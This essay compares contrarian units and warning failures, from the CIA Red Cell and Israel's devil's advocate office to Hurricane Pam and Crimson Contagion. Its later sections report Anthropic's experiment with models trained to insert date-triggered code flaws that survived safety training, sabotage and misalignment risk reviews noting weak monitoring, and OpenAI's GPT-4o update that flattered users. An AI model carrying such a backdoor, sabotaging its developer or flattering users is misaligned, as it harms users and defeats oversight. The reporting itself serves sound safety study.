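William Colby had run the CIA for about a month when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. In that day's bulletin, CIA analysts wrote that starting a war made little sense for Egypt and would be "suicidal" for the Syrian president. Similar reasoning had misled Kent's office about Cuba. Colby accepted that the analysts had most of the facts but misread them, and he wanted their work to include an "automatic challenge" to the consensus. Late in 1973, one of his staff noted that everyone wanted such a mechanism but predicted a quarrel over the details.

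The staff first tried the idea on a small scale. In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, one of Colby's deputies, had an officer play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, and by November the staff had run three such experiments. They also interviewed current and former managers of analysis, most of whom opposed a permanent office.

Some managers said people should argue about a paper while writing it, and that a separate office would come in too late. Others thought playing a role drives an advocate to ever more extreme positions, partly because everyone knows it is a role. One senior officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an opposing paper if the agencies had no reason to think it correct. George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for national estimates, added that majorities are sometimes wrong but it would be "rash" to assume they always are.

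Richard Shryock, who had led the inquiry into the 1973 failure, thought the challenger should mainly address the analysts rather than policymakers. An outsider who did not share the analysts' preconceptions or read all of the day's reporting could remind them of something they had overlooked, even without knowing more than they did.

The staff listed options ranging from a single temporary challenger to an office as large as Carver's. They observed that managers preferred those "least likely to have a real impact".

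In February 1975 Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, sent Colby a compromise proposal. A devil's advocate would work on a paper only if it was unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious damage if wrong. Carver, who was in charge of producing the estimates, would decide when to appoint one, although he had just told Wilson that he did not want a formal mechanism. No known record shows that Colby acted on the proposal.

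A year later, under pressure from President Ford's intelligence advisers, the CIA gave teams of outside experts access to its intelligence on Soviet forces. The outsiders who studied air defence and missile accuracy worked quietly with the agency's analysts. Another team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, wrote a long polemic about Soviet aims, which soon leaked. "Team B" came to mean politics disguised as analysis. In 2005 the commission on the Iraq failure still recommended contrarian groups "licensed to be troublesome", but it warned that they must not simply take a harder line than everyone else, as Team B had.

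### The CIA Red Cell

Around midnight on 12 September 2001, the CIA's director, George Tenet, called two senior colleagues to his office. According to an account reproduced on the blog Isegoria, he asked for a group that would "tell me things others don't" and make senior officials uncomfortable. Jami Miscik, a senior manager of analysts, and two colleagues formed the group the next morning.

The agency had done little of this work on terrorism before. Its inspector general later found only one example of alternative analysis by the counterterrorism analysts in question, who said they "did not have the luxury". Analysts also risked ridicule, according to Mark Henshaw in WORLD's *Red Cell insider*. Henshaw, who spent three years in the unit according to The CyberWire's *The Red Cell*, says that on 10 September colleagues would probably have laughed at an analyst who predicted that terrorists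 would fly hijacked aircraft into buildings, but two days later would have treated the same analyst as a prophet.

The first Red Cell had six or seven members, none of them an expert on terrorism and only one a Middle East specialist. They included junior and senior CIA analysts, a CIA case officer and an analyst from the National Security Agency. Micah Zenko explains the choice in *Red Team*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion to launch his 2015 book on such units. He says experts know the detail but are the least likely to see another way of framing a problem. Carmen Medina, a senior CIA analyst, thought the group was too male and too white, and so missed how people in developing countries might see things.

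Members wrote three-page memos. In one, "The View from Usama's Cave", they imagined what Osama bin Laden might be thinking. A memo of 13 March 2003, about offering Saddam Hussein exile, is numbered 107, so the unit was finishing about one every five days if it had numbered them in order from the start. It later covered most regions and subjects, and analysts from other agencies joined it for limited tours.

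WikiLeaks published two CIA Red Cell memos in 2010. *What If Foreigners See the United States as an “Exporter of Terrorism”?* (2010) collects cases of Americans who took part in or paid for violence abroad, including David Headley, who scouted targets for the 2008 attack on Mumbai, which killed more than 160 people. The memo then puts the United States in the position of the countries it usually presses for help. A foreign government might demand that Washington hand over an American suspect and, if refused, might stop handing over suspects itself. In an extreme case, it might seize an American on US soil.

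The Los Angeles Times' *‘Secret’ CIA memo on WikiLeaks is not very revelatory* (2010) compares the memo to the musings of a Washington think tank and finds no new revelations in it. This criticism is weak because the unit's job was to reinterpret known facts. The Register's *Wikileaks publishes secret CIA memo* (2010) quotes the CIA making a similar point to reporters, that such papers are meant "to simply provoke thought". A more serious weakness is that the memo contains no probabilities or signposts, so nobody can score its accuracy or tell when to start worrying.

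The other leaked memo, CIA Red Cell's *Afghanistan* (2010), challenges the assumption that public indifference would let France and Germany keep their troops in Afghanistan. Both countries had sent more troops even though 80 percent of people polled in each opposed doing so. Their leaders could do this because hardly anyone cared much. At most 1.3 percent of respondents called Afghanistan their country's most urgent issue. The memo warned that this indifference could turn into hostility if casualties rose that spring and summer. Neither country left in 2010, but France withdrew its combat troops early in 2012, after an Afghan soldier had killed several French soldiers. The memo may therefore have been right about the effect of casualties but expected it too soon.

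Most of the memo is advice on persuading Europeans to support the war, for example by telling the French what a Taliban victory would mean for girls' schools. It questioned whether public apathy would last but not whether the war was going well enough to deserve support, which made it a much safer kind of dissent than Tenet had asked for.

### What insiders say about its influence

Paul Frandano, who helped run the unit for its first four years, says Tenet "charged us to piss off senior analysts", and by all accounts it succeeded. Some analysts resented having outsiders question their work, and others later admitted they had envied the unit's freedom. Philip Mudd, then a senior counterterrorism manager, did not object to the memos but always asked, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?"

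Zenko says the Red Cell has "tremendous appeal and traction" in the intelligence agencies. Teaching notes for his book, also from the Council on Foreign Relations, list the Red Cell's analyses before the 2011 raid on bin Laden's house as a success. The raid killed bin Laden there, but that does not show whether the Red Cell's work improved the decision.

Outsiders cannot know how often the unit was right, how many false alarms it raised or whether a memo ever changed a president's mind, because they have seen only a handful of its memos, chosen by leakers and declassification officials. The CIA may not know either, since scoring "what if" memos would require a record of what readers believed before and after reading them. The Red Cell had existed for a year when the agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so having one did not protect them from error.

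### Israel's devil's advocate office

After the 1973 war the Israeli government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. In April 1974 the commission blamed military intelligence for clinging to the belief that Egypt would not attack until it could strike Israel's air bases, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. No other agency was strong enough to contest this view, so the commission recommended building up research elsewhere in the government. Military intelligence also created an office to argue against its own assessments. Israelis call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely".

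The head of the office ranks below the generals whose judgments he disputes, but he can write to them directly. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of research in military intelligence, wrote in 2007 that the office's memos went to the chief of military intelligence and all the major decision makers. He described its staff as experienced officers whom other analysts respected. The staff also wrote papers on sudden changes for the worse that nobody else expected. In 1985, the CIA's journal reprinted an Israeli officer's article on how the office worked.

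On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a report by Israel's Channel 12 that the unit's head had challenged the prevailing assessment four times in the preceding weeks. He sent written notes on 21 and 26 September, and made his case at an annual strategy session on 26 September and at a weekly debate in front of the head of military intelligence on 27 September. He said the notes reached "all decision-makers in the military and the political echelon".

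He argued that Hamas "would soon launch a confrontation with Israel", although the prevailing view was that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. He thought it would act because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia, and because the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery.

The account comes from a letter the officer wrote on 3 December, two months after the attack. He had a strong motive to remember his warnings as clearer than they were, and hindsight makes that easy. But he gave exact dates and said many people had received the notes, so an investigator with access to the files could check his claims.

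| Warning | What it covered | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| The devil's advocate's notes and talks, September 2023 | Hamas's motive, and a confrontation "soon" | The day, place, method and scale |
| A Hamas attack plan that Israel obtained more than a year earlier | The method and many of the targets | Whether Hamas was able and willing to carry it out, and when |
| Reports from surveillance soldiers on the Gaza border | Activity near the fence | What Hamas meant by it |

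A minister who fully believed the notes might still not have moved troops to the border. Several earlier confrontations with groups in Gaza had consisted mainly of rocket fire and air strikes, so the natural precaution would have been to ready the air defences. The attack plan would have drawn attention to the fence, but officers who read it thought it too ambitious for Hamas. The devil's advocate's argument about intent would have been far stronger if combined with the evidence about method that other people held.

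The army published the main findings of its own inquiry in February 2025. Its investigators concluded that officers had assumed for years that Hamas was deterred and did not want a large war, and that the army had not prepared for a mass assault. The devil's advocate says he attacked this belief about Hamas. If his account is accurate, his dissent reached the people at the top and they kept their view, so a lack of access does not explain the failure. It is not publicly known whether they read his notes or how they weighed them.

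### Discounting a permanent dissenter

At the launch of Zenko's book, Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested that a unit marginalises itself by taking a name like Red Cell, because colleagues who know that its members' job is to disagree can dismiss them as gadflies. Zenko partly agreed. Tenet had picked the name because it sounded conspiratorial, but over time people grew used to the Red Cell thinking differently.

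Some of this discounting is rational. Suppose a minister puts the chance of an attack at 5 percent and receives a paper arguing that one is coming. If the office writes an opposing paper on every important judgment, right or wrong, the paper's arrival is no evidence of an attack, and the estimate should stay at 5 percent. Now suppose the office dissents selectively, from 60 percent of the judgments that turn out to be wrong and 10 percent of those that turn out to be right. By the arithmetic used earlier for the banks' reports, its dissent should raise the minister's estimate to 24 percent.

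A paper written on assignment may still contain a good argument or a neglected fact, so it is worth reading even if the fact that it was written carries little weight. But an office can earn more attention by saying publicly when it agrees. It could report that it had tried for a week to overturn a judgment and failed, and state its own probability whenever it dissents. Readers would then know whether the author believed the argument, which mattered in the experiments comparing sincere dissenters with assigned ones. The Israeli officer seems to have believed what he wrote, but the name of his office implies that it always argues the opposite view.

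Haass's objection is not decisive, because ordinary dissenters fare no better. The Israeli army also ignored the surveillance soldiers on the Gaza border, who had no contrarian label.

### Access, careers, rotation and topics

These two cases are too few to establish what makes a unit effective, and neither has a scored record. They do show some arrangements that are likely to fail.

Access to decision makers is probably necessary, but the Israeli case suggests that it is not enough. Zenko's first rule is that the boss must want the unit, because otherwise it gets neither money nor information and nobody uses its findings. His starkest example is a small team at the Federal Aviation Administration that repeatedly smuggled weapons past airport screeners in the years before 2001. The team reported the gaps, but the agency did little about them. Mudd's question suggests a further test: whether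 the reader can act on a memo. A contrarian can give a doubtful reader something to agree to by ending with one small request, such as an extra patrol for two weeks.

Members also need protection for their careers. Tenet's order to annoy people provided some, at least while he was director. Rotating analysts through on short tours brings in people who have not yet absorbed the unit's habits, but it makes protection more important, because an analyst returning to an ordinary job may soon work for someone whose estimate he or she has just attacked. One remedy would be to have someone outside that chain of command write the analyst's appraisal. Almost nothing is public about the later careers of people who served in either unit.

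The Red Cell differs most from Wilson's 1975 plan in its freedom to choose topics. Its charge, printed in the margin of both leaked memos, covers "the full range of analytic issues". But Zenko says that a controversial memo on a problem the White House is not worried about will go unread, so the CIA tried to time the memos to the president's schedule. That gets them read, but it steers the unit towards subjects leaders are already thinking about, where surprise is least likely. A better approach is to link a warning about an unexpected danger to a decision already scheduled. The Israeli officer did something like this when he linked his warning to the talks with Saudi Arabia.

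### Counterparts at an AI developer

The closest match inside a frontier AI developer is Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which Evan Hubinger started in early 2024. The team looks for ways that Anthropic's methods for making models safe, and for testing whether they are safe, could fail. Because it tries to prove that the company's plans will not work, a serious attempt that finds nothing gives some reassurance, but no guarantee.

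*Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2024) also describes a formal role for Hubinger's team. Under the company's safety framework, staff write a report on what a new model can do and, where necessary, another on the safeguards. The team looks for flaws in both reports, as a "second line of defense" behind the people who did the work. Its reviews inform the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decisions on releasing models.

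The team can also create the danger it warns about under controlled conditions, which neither the Red Cell nor the Israeli office could do. In its best-known experiment, members trained models to insert security flaws into code when the date appeared to be the following year. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment did not show that such models arise naturally, but it showed that the company might be unable to fix one that did. The obvious next step is to look for better methods and test them on the same models.

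Anthropic has also published some of the team's criticism. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that lead to catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review by Hubinger and Daniel Ziegler and an outside review by the evaluation group METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted material, including a draft of the internal review. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a later model, the company again shared the unredacted report and the stress-testing team's draft. Outsiders could therefore check whether the company had ignored its dissenters' objections. No comparable arrangement is known for the CIA or Israeli units.

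METR went further in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

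Jurkovic and colleagues avoided the gadfly problem by agreeing with the conclusion while rejecting much of the reasoning. Their criticism also matters in practice, because safety that rests on a model's limited ability shrinks as models become more capable, even if nothing else changes.

The review was limited because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part. The company removed nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days earlier, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people, about the size of the first Red Cell.

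METR's greater access came with more secrecy. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, covers the risk that AI will dangerously speed up AI research. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Disagreement about a signpost is the kind of dissent a developer most needs to hear. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports the wider investigation, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that material had been redacted, so readers at least know what kind of gap there is.

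| | CIA Red Cell | Israeli office | Stress-Testing team | METR in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Memos timed to the president's schedule | Notes to military and political leaders | Reviews for the chief executive | Internal report, then much more private data |
| **Protection** | The director's backing at first | Little is public | Little is public | Works for another organisation, but needs the company's permission |
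| **Rotation** | Limited tours | Little is public | No published rule | No published rule |
| **Topics** | Almost anything | Prevailing assessments, and changes nobody expects | The company's safety methods and reports | Risks the company has reported on |

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke, and is too close to the people it reviews. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The criticism is sound if METR is supposed to work like a bank supervisor, a comparison that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made. But a contrarian unit has a smaller job. The Red Cell had no authority either, and its members worked for the agency they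 criticised. METR's published disagreement over the warning threshold suggests that its ties have not silenced it, although outsiders cannot tell what it might have written without them.

Independence is a greater problem for the internal team. Anthropic argues that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but employees of AI companies normally do. Hubinger's team might lose money if its warnings delayed a model.

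Both counterparts mainly examine hazards that the company already tracks. A reviewer who receives a report on misalignment can challenge its tests, safeguards and account of how harm might happen. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) even includes the claim that its threat modelling for misalignment is sufficient, which reviewers can dispute. But reviewers have no such material to examine when a hazard has no report of its own. The team's broad mandate might allow it to raise such a hazard, though its published work concentrates on misaligned models.

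In the payments case, neither body would normally see the decision to leave synchronised agents off the tracked list. A few employees on one-year tours could review it if they were free to choose their topics. They would send the chief executive a two-page memo shortly before the company next revised the list. The memo would give the probability they actually believed, say 15 percent, and ask only for the test on 10,000 copies of the agent.

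## Warnings that were given and not acted on

The Israeli devil's advocate's notes in September 2023 apparently reached the people in charge and changed nothing. Researchers use the term warning–response gap for cases where the right person receives a warning and nobody acts. Studies of conflict prevention usually attribute the gap to leaders' lack of political will. *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) instead treats it as a problem of persuasion and examines why some warnings change minds while others do not.

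### From warning to action

A warning works only if the recipient notices it, believes it, ranks it above other concerns and acts on it. In July 2021 a European flood service warned western and central Europe three days before the heavy rain, and the German weather service issued a more specific warning the day before. The floods still surprised many people and killed more than 180 in Germany. The Civil Protection Knowledge Network's *Why warning systems fail* (2026) attributes such failures partly to poorly tailored messages and earlier false alarms.

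*A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer et al.) says that a warning may contain claims about what will happen, why it matters to the recipient and what to do. A recipient can believe a warning that makes only the first claim and still see no reason to act. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) adds that researchers should distinguish signs of trouble from warnings. In the payments case, a report of bunched transfers is a sign, while an engineer gives a warning by telling the chief executive that the bunching could lead to a payments failure and asking for a limit on transfers.

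A study of warnings before the conflicts in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine concluded that other researchers had overestimated how many real warnings leaders received. Many of the warnings were vague or hedged. *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020) explains that leaders hear warnings constantly, usually with a request for money, and learn to look for what the person giving each warning stands to gain. One of the most successful warnings was that an escalation would upset evangelical Christians and could lose leaders votes.

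Meyer also found that the most effective warners tended to share the political outlook of the leader they warned. This makes surprise harder to avoid, because such people are less likely to see what the leader has missed. All four conflicts he studied happened, so his evidence leaves out false alarms.

### When ignoring a warning pays

Precautions cost money immediately, while their benefits are uncertain and often invisible. Suppose the payments company could prevent a jam by delaying an update for a month, at a cost of $10 million. A jam would cost $400 million in total, but only $40 million of that would fall on the company. The delay would cost the company another $2 million because investors would think it had overreacted. They would think this even if the danger was real, because they would see the delay but no jam.

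| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of the delay** | $10 million | $12 million |
| **Loss from a jam** | $400 million | $40 million |
| **Delay pays if the probability of a jam is above** | 2.5% | 30% |

In general, a decision maker gains by ignoring a warning that society would want heeded when

C/H < p < (C + F)/(sH),

where p is the probability of harm, C the cost of the precaution, H the total harm, s the share of the harm that falls on the decision maker, and F the cost of seeming to overreact. Two banks' reports raised the team's estimate from 5 to 24 percent in the earlier example. Society would want the delay at either figure, and the company would lose money by agreeing to it at either. A manager with a conscience might delay anyway, but would have to justify it to colleagues who had done the same sum.

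People who give warnings face a similar calculation. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* presents a mathematical model, inspired by the World Health Organization, of an agency that must choose between getting a proper response today and protecting its reputation for the next danger. US Navy captain Brett Crozier lost his command in 2020 after copying too many people into a blunt warning about Covid-19 on his ship. Leaders also remember false alarms. Meyer notes that critics accused the British government of overreacting to swine flu in 2009, and thinks the memory may have contributed to European officials underestimating Covid-19.

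### Hurricane Pam

In August 2000, Louisiana's emergency planners asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay for a plan in case a major hurricane flooded New Orleans. FEMA did not reply. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), describes the years of budget problems and contract disputes that followed. When money arrived in 2004, FEMA found the proposed exercise too expensive, and the planners cut six of its 14 topics, including evacuation before the storm. Witnesses said other studies had already covered evacuation.

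In July 2004, more than 300 people spent eight days planning for a fictional storm called Pam. FEMA then postponed a follow-up session because it could not find $15,000 for travel, about 1 percent of what it eventually committed to the project. The session on transport did not take place until late July 2005, a month before Hurricane Katrina.

| What the planners foresaw | What they prepared | What was missing in Katrina |
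|---|---|---|
| Rescued people would need medical care | Staging areas for treatment, which rescuers used | Food, water and transport for many people whom rescuers left on dry ground for days |
| Tens of thousands would need transport after the storm | A timetable for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers | The buses, which no level of government had arranged |
| Floodwater would trap hospital patients | Improved plans for temporary medical care | A way to evacuate hospitals and nursing homes |

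Pam's scenario included 67,000 deaths, more than 40 times Katrina's toll of just over 1,500, but it correctly identified most of the practical problems. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports that state and local officials told senators that ideas from the exercise had reduced the damage. The committee agreed that the exercise had improved the response, and thought an earlier one would have improved it much more.

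Officials in Washington knew of the danger. President Bush's deputy national security adviser received a detailed briefing in New Orleans in November 2003 and reported to the White House. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, was "almost sure" that the later report on Pam never reached the White House, according to the Sun Journal (2005). Some senators write in their additional views in *Hurricane Katrina* that Brown also said he had told senior White House staff several times that his agency could not handle a catastrophe. He was defending his own record by then, but the evidence for the 2003 briefing does not depend on his word.

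FEMA's staff also believed the warning. Two days before Katrina came ashore, they wrote that it would be worse than the simulated Hurricane Pam. For most of the preceding five years, however, officials had given a possible hurricane lower priority than the problems they already had, and when Katrina came they had too little time to arrange evacuation buses.

### Crimson Contagion

In August 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) led a four-day exercise with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists caught a new influenza virus in China and spread it around the world, and forecasters expected 586,000 American deaths. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists what went wrong:

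- HHS was supposed to lead the national response but had no authority to give other departments tasks, and no money to pay them.
- It would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines, protective equipment and other supplies.
- The country lacked the factories or raw materials to make enough masks, syringes and drugs, and other countries would be trying to buy the same things.
- States did not know which channel to use when they asked for help.

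The official in charge, Robert Kadlec, dated his covering message 9 December 2019. Covid-19 cases began to appear in the United States in late January. HHS and FEMA officials later told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had been unable to act on the findings before the pandemic began. According to HuffPost, the New York Times also found that the administration had done little about many of the lessons.

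Officials could not have built a mask industry in five months, but they could have agreed on a channel for states' requests. The more serious failure is that many of the problems were years old. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) counts 74 interdepartmental exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019. GAO studied 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks and found 155 problems that crossed departmental lines, including 54 with coordination and 52 with information sharing. Both kinds caused trouble again during Covid-19.

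The 19 reports were not a representative sample, and the auditors did not check whether agencies had fixed each problem. Agencies had rewritten several plans after earlier outbreaks, but they did not routinely compare the results of one exercise with the next, so officials could keep finding the same problem without anyone asking why it persisted.

### OpenAI's flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to please is called sycophancy. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

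OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

| Check before launch | Result |
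|---|---|
| Standard tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Long conversations with expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

OpenAI considered holding back the update because of the testers' impressions, but launched it because users in the trial liked it. The company now says this was "the wrong call".

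OpenAI gave the trial too much weight. It had partly trained the model to earn users' approval, then treated that approval as evidence that the model was good. Both an excellent model and a flattering one would probably have passed. The testers' unease was more independent evidence because they were judging how the model behaved, not only whether they enjoyed using it.

The testers' comments were closer to a sign than a warning, however. None of them explicitly identified flattery as the problem, and OpenAI does not report that anyone described what it might do to a vulnerable user. Yet staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on the model. Nobody had connected that work to the decision to launch. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company was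 in effect watching for sycophancy but had no signpost that would have required anyone to act.

OpenAI published this account a week after the release, while under public criticism, and outsiders cannot check it. It omits how many testers objected and how often they had felt the same about earlier updates. Those figures would help show how much weight their unease deserved.

The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. It also plans to let volunteers try some models before release. Of these measures, the volunteer trials are the most suitable when evidence is weak, because a manager who would not cancel a launch over a tester's feeling might agree to another week of trials.

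### Agreed actions, written replies and legal protection

A developer can make ignoring a warning less attractive by agreeing on a response in advance and tying it to a signpost. The payments company could write and test a limit on its agents' transfers now, and switch it on if the two banks' reports arrive. If the limit cost $1 million and prevented a jam as reliably as the delay, the company would gain from using it whenever the probability of a jam was above 2.5 percent. This assumes that nobody accuses the manager of overreacting, an accusation that is less likely if the manager is following a rule everyone accepted beforehand.

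*Warning without response*, from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, criticizes conflict-prediction systems for seldom including such prepared actions. Prepared actions can still fail, as they did after the Hurricane Pam exercise. The timetable called for buses and drivers from "Local/State/Federal" sources 50 hours before landfall, so each level of government could expect another to provide them. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan two days before Katrina's landfall, when the buses should already have been in place. An agreed response therefore needs one named person, money and a rehearsal. People can also disagree about whether a signpost has appeared, as METR and Anthropic did over an early warning threshold. Someone who does not profit from the launch should decide whether it has.

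Responses agreed in advance cover only dangers that somebody has foreseen. For other warnings, a developer could require the recipient to reply in writing within, say, 30 days, stating whether they doubt the danger, consider other things more urgent or lack the authority to act. The sender would then know what to do next, and there would be a record of the reply. Meyer told King's College London that leaders who reject warnings from trustworthy sources should be accountable for it. A leader who expects to be held accountable has more to lose from ignoring a good warning.

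Recording warnings can also cause problems. The University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?* observes that a warning shifts some responsibility to the recipient, who may see it as an attempt to avoid blame. If every memo required a reply, cautious employees might send dozens to protect themselves. Written agreement also doesn't guarantee action. After Covid-19, GAO made 16 recommendations, including that departments routinely look for patterns in the results of exercises, and the departments generally agreed. In 2022, a new national strategy abolished the committee that was to oversee the work, and GAO closed all 16 recommendations as no longer valid.

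California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, reduces the risk to people who give warnings. Employees who work on critical safety risks can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, either to the authorities or to a manager with power to act, and developers may not punish them for it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report.

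But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. OpenAI's testers would have gained little from these protections, because a model that feels slightly off is far from that threshold. An engineer who feared an accidental payments jam probably couldn't rely on them either.

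### When most warnings are wrong

Leaders can reply that they have to ignore most warnings because most are wrong. *Early Warning and Early Response*, from the peacebuilding network GPPAC, calls the value of early warning unproven, partly because past predictions were inaccurate. In the first invented example, only 8 of the warning office's 40 warnings were right, and a government that took drastic action on all 40 would soon run out of money and patience.

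This defence applies quite well to the case of OpenAI's testers, whose complaint was vague. It is much weaker for Katrina, because emergency managers had recognised that particular danger for years and *Hurricane Katrina* finds "no lack of information" about it. *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy* (Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer, 2020) proposes judging such cases by six standards of performance and three mitigating factors, which is fairer than assuming that any ignored warning should have been obvious.

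Acting on a warning can also be worthwhile when most warnings are false. If a warning has a 20 percent chance of being right, a $10 million precaution against a $400 million loss is a bargain for society. The company in the example would refuse it, but might pay for an inexpensive test first. Suppose its staff send in 100 warnings and 5 are real. A test that catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags 5 of the other 95 leaves nine warnings, of which 44 percent are real. That is above the 30 percent at which a delay pays for the company. The chief executive would have nine cases to consider instead of 100, but the test would have dismissed one real danger.

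## Wargames and tabletop exercises

Hurricane Pam and Crimson Contagion showed officials practical problems, but both exercises simulated disasters that planners already feared. A developer choosing which hazards to track also needs to know whether an exercise can reveal a danger that nobody had thought of.

In a tabletop exercise, participants play roles and discuss how they would respond to an unfolding scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version that RAND calls a "Day After" exercise. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing the US president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend. In the second turn, the expert reports a new development, which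 usually makes the crisis worse. Designers call such a planned event an inject. In the debrief, the facilitator asks the players how they now judge their first decisions, and some groups also work backwards to identify what could have prevented the crisis. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts later compare the notes from several groups.

Players in a wargame take opposing sides, unlike in a tabletop exercise, where nobody plays the adversary. An umpire decides what happens when the players' moves interact, using fixed rules, dice, a computer model or personal judgement.

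Players have to respond to one another, so they can find a hazard that a list would miss. Suppose the payments company holds an exercise with people playing its head of operations, a bank's treasurer, a central banker and the agents' owners. Payments start to slow, and the head of operations takes the obvious precaution of switching off every agent. The player representing the owners points out that several million people will now open their banking apps to pay their bills by hand. The treasurer closes the app to protect the bank's systems. The central banker, who sees only that people cannot reach their money, issues a statement that frightens them further.

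Each decision was sensible for the person who made it, yet the company's emergency switch has become a hazard. A safety team working alone would probably have listed the switch only as a safeguard. But the umpire had to guess whether the app would be overwhelmed, and if that guess was wrong, the danger the players found is not real.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million wargame that combined computer simulation with troops in the field. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, the enemy force. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that obtains declassified documents, Red attacked from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, and defeated a US Navy battle group in ten minutes.

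Van Riper used existing tools. Less than two years earlier, suicide bombers in a small boat had crippled the American destroyer USS Cole. He discovered how much damage a commander could do to a modern fleet by combining cheap weapons in one sudden attack. This new use for existing tools is the fourth of the Defense Intelligence Agency's types of surprise, and a planner who only listed Red's weapons could easily have missed it.

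Van Riper's notes, in the National Security Archive's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2024), describe another effect of having people play the roles. He kept many of his plans from the ambassador who played Red's supreme leader. He suspected that the ambassador was also hiding his real intentions, and confirmed this when the exercise ended. An analyst who treated Red as a single actor would not have considered that its general and ruler might be deceiving each other.

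The controllers then put the sunken ships back into play, which was reasonable because thousands of troops were waiting to carry out field trials and would have learned little if the war had ended at once. But the controllers also restricted Red's next moves, for example by forbidding it to fire on aircraft bringing in American troops. Van Riper called the exercise "rigged". Before it began, the general in charge had told reporters that it was "the key to military transformation", so a defeat would have embarrassed the people running it. With Red restricted, an American victory was no longer good evidence that the new methods of fighting worked.

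The report on the exercise set off internal warnings about low-tech warfare, so the military did not suppress the finding entirely. But when Nate Jones, then at the National Security Archive, requested the report in 2013, the Pentagon took 11 years to release part of it. Ten minutes of simulated fighting also did not establish how well real ships would have defended themselves. The controllers could have recorded the defeat as the result of a first run, labelled the restart as a second, and tested the fleet's defences separately.

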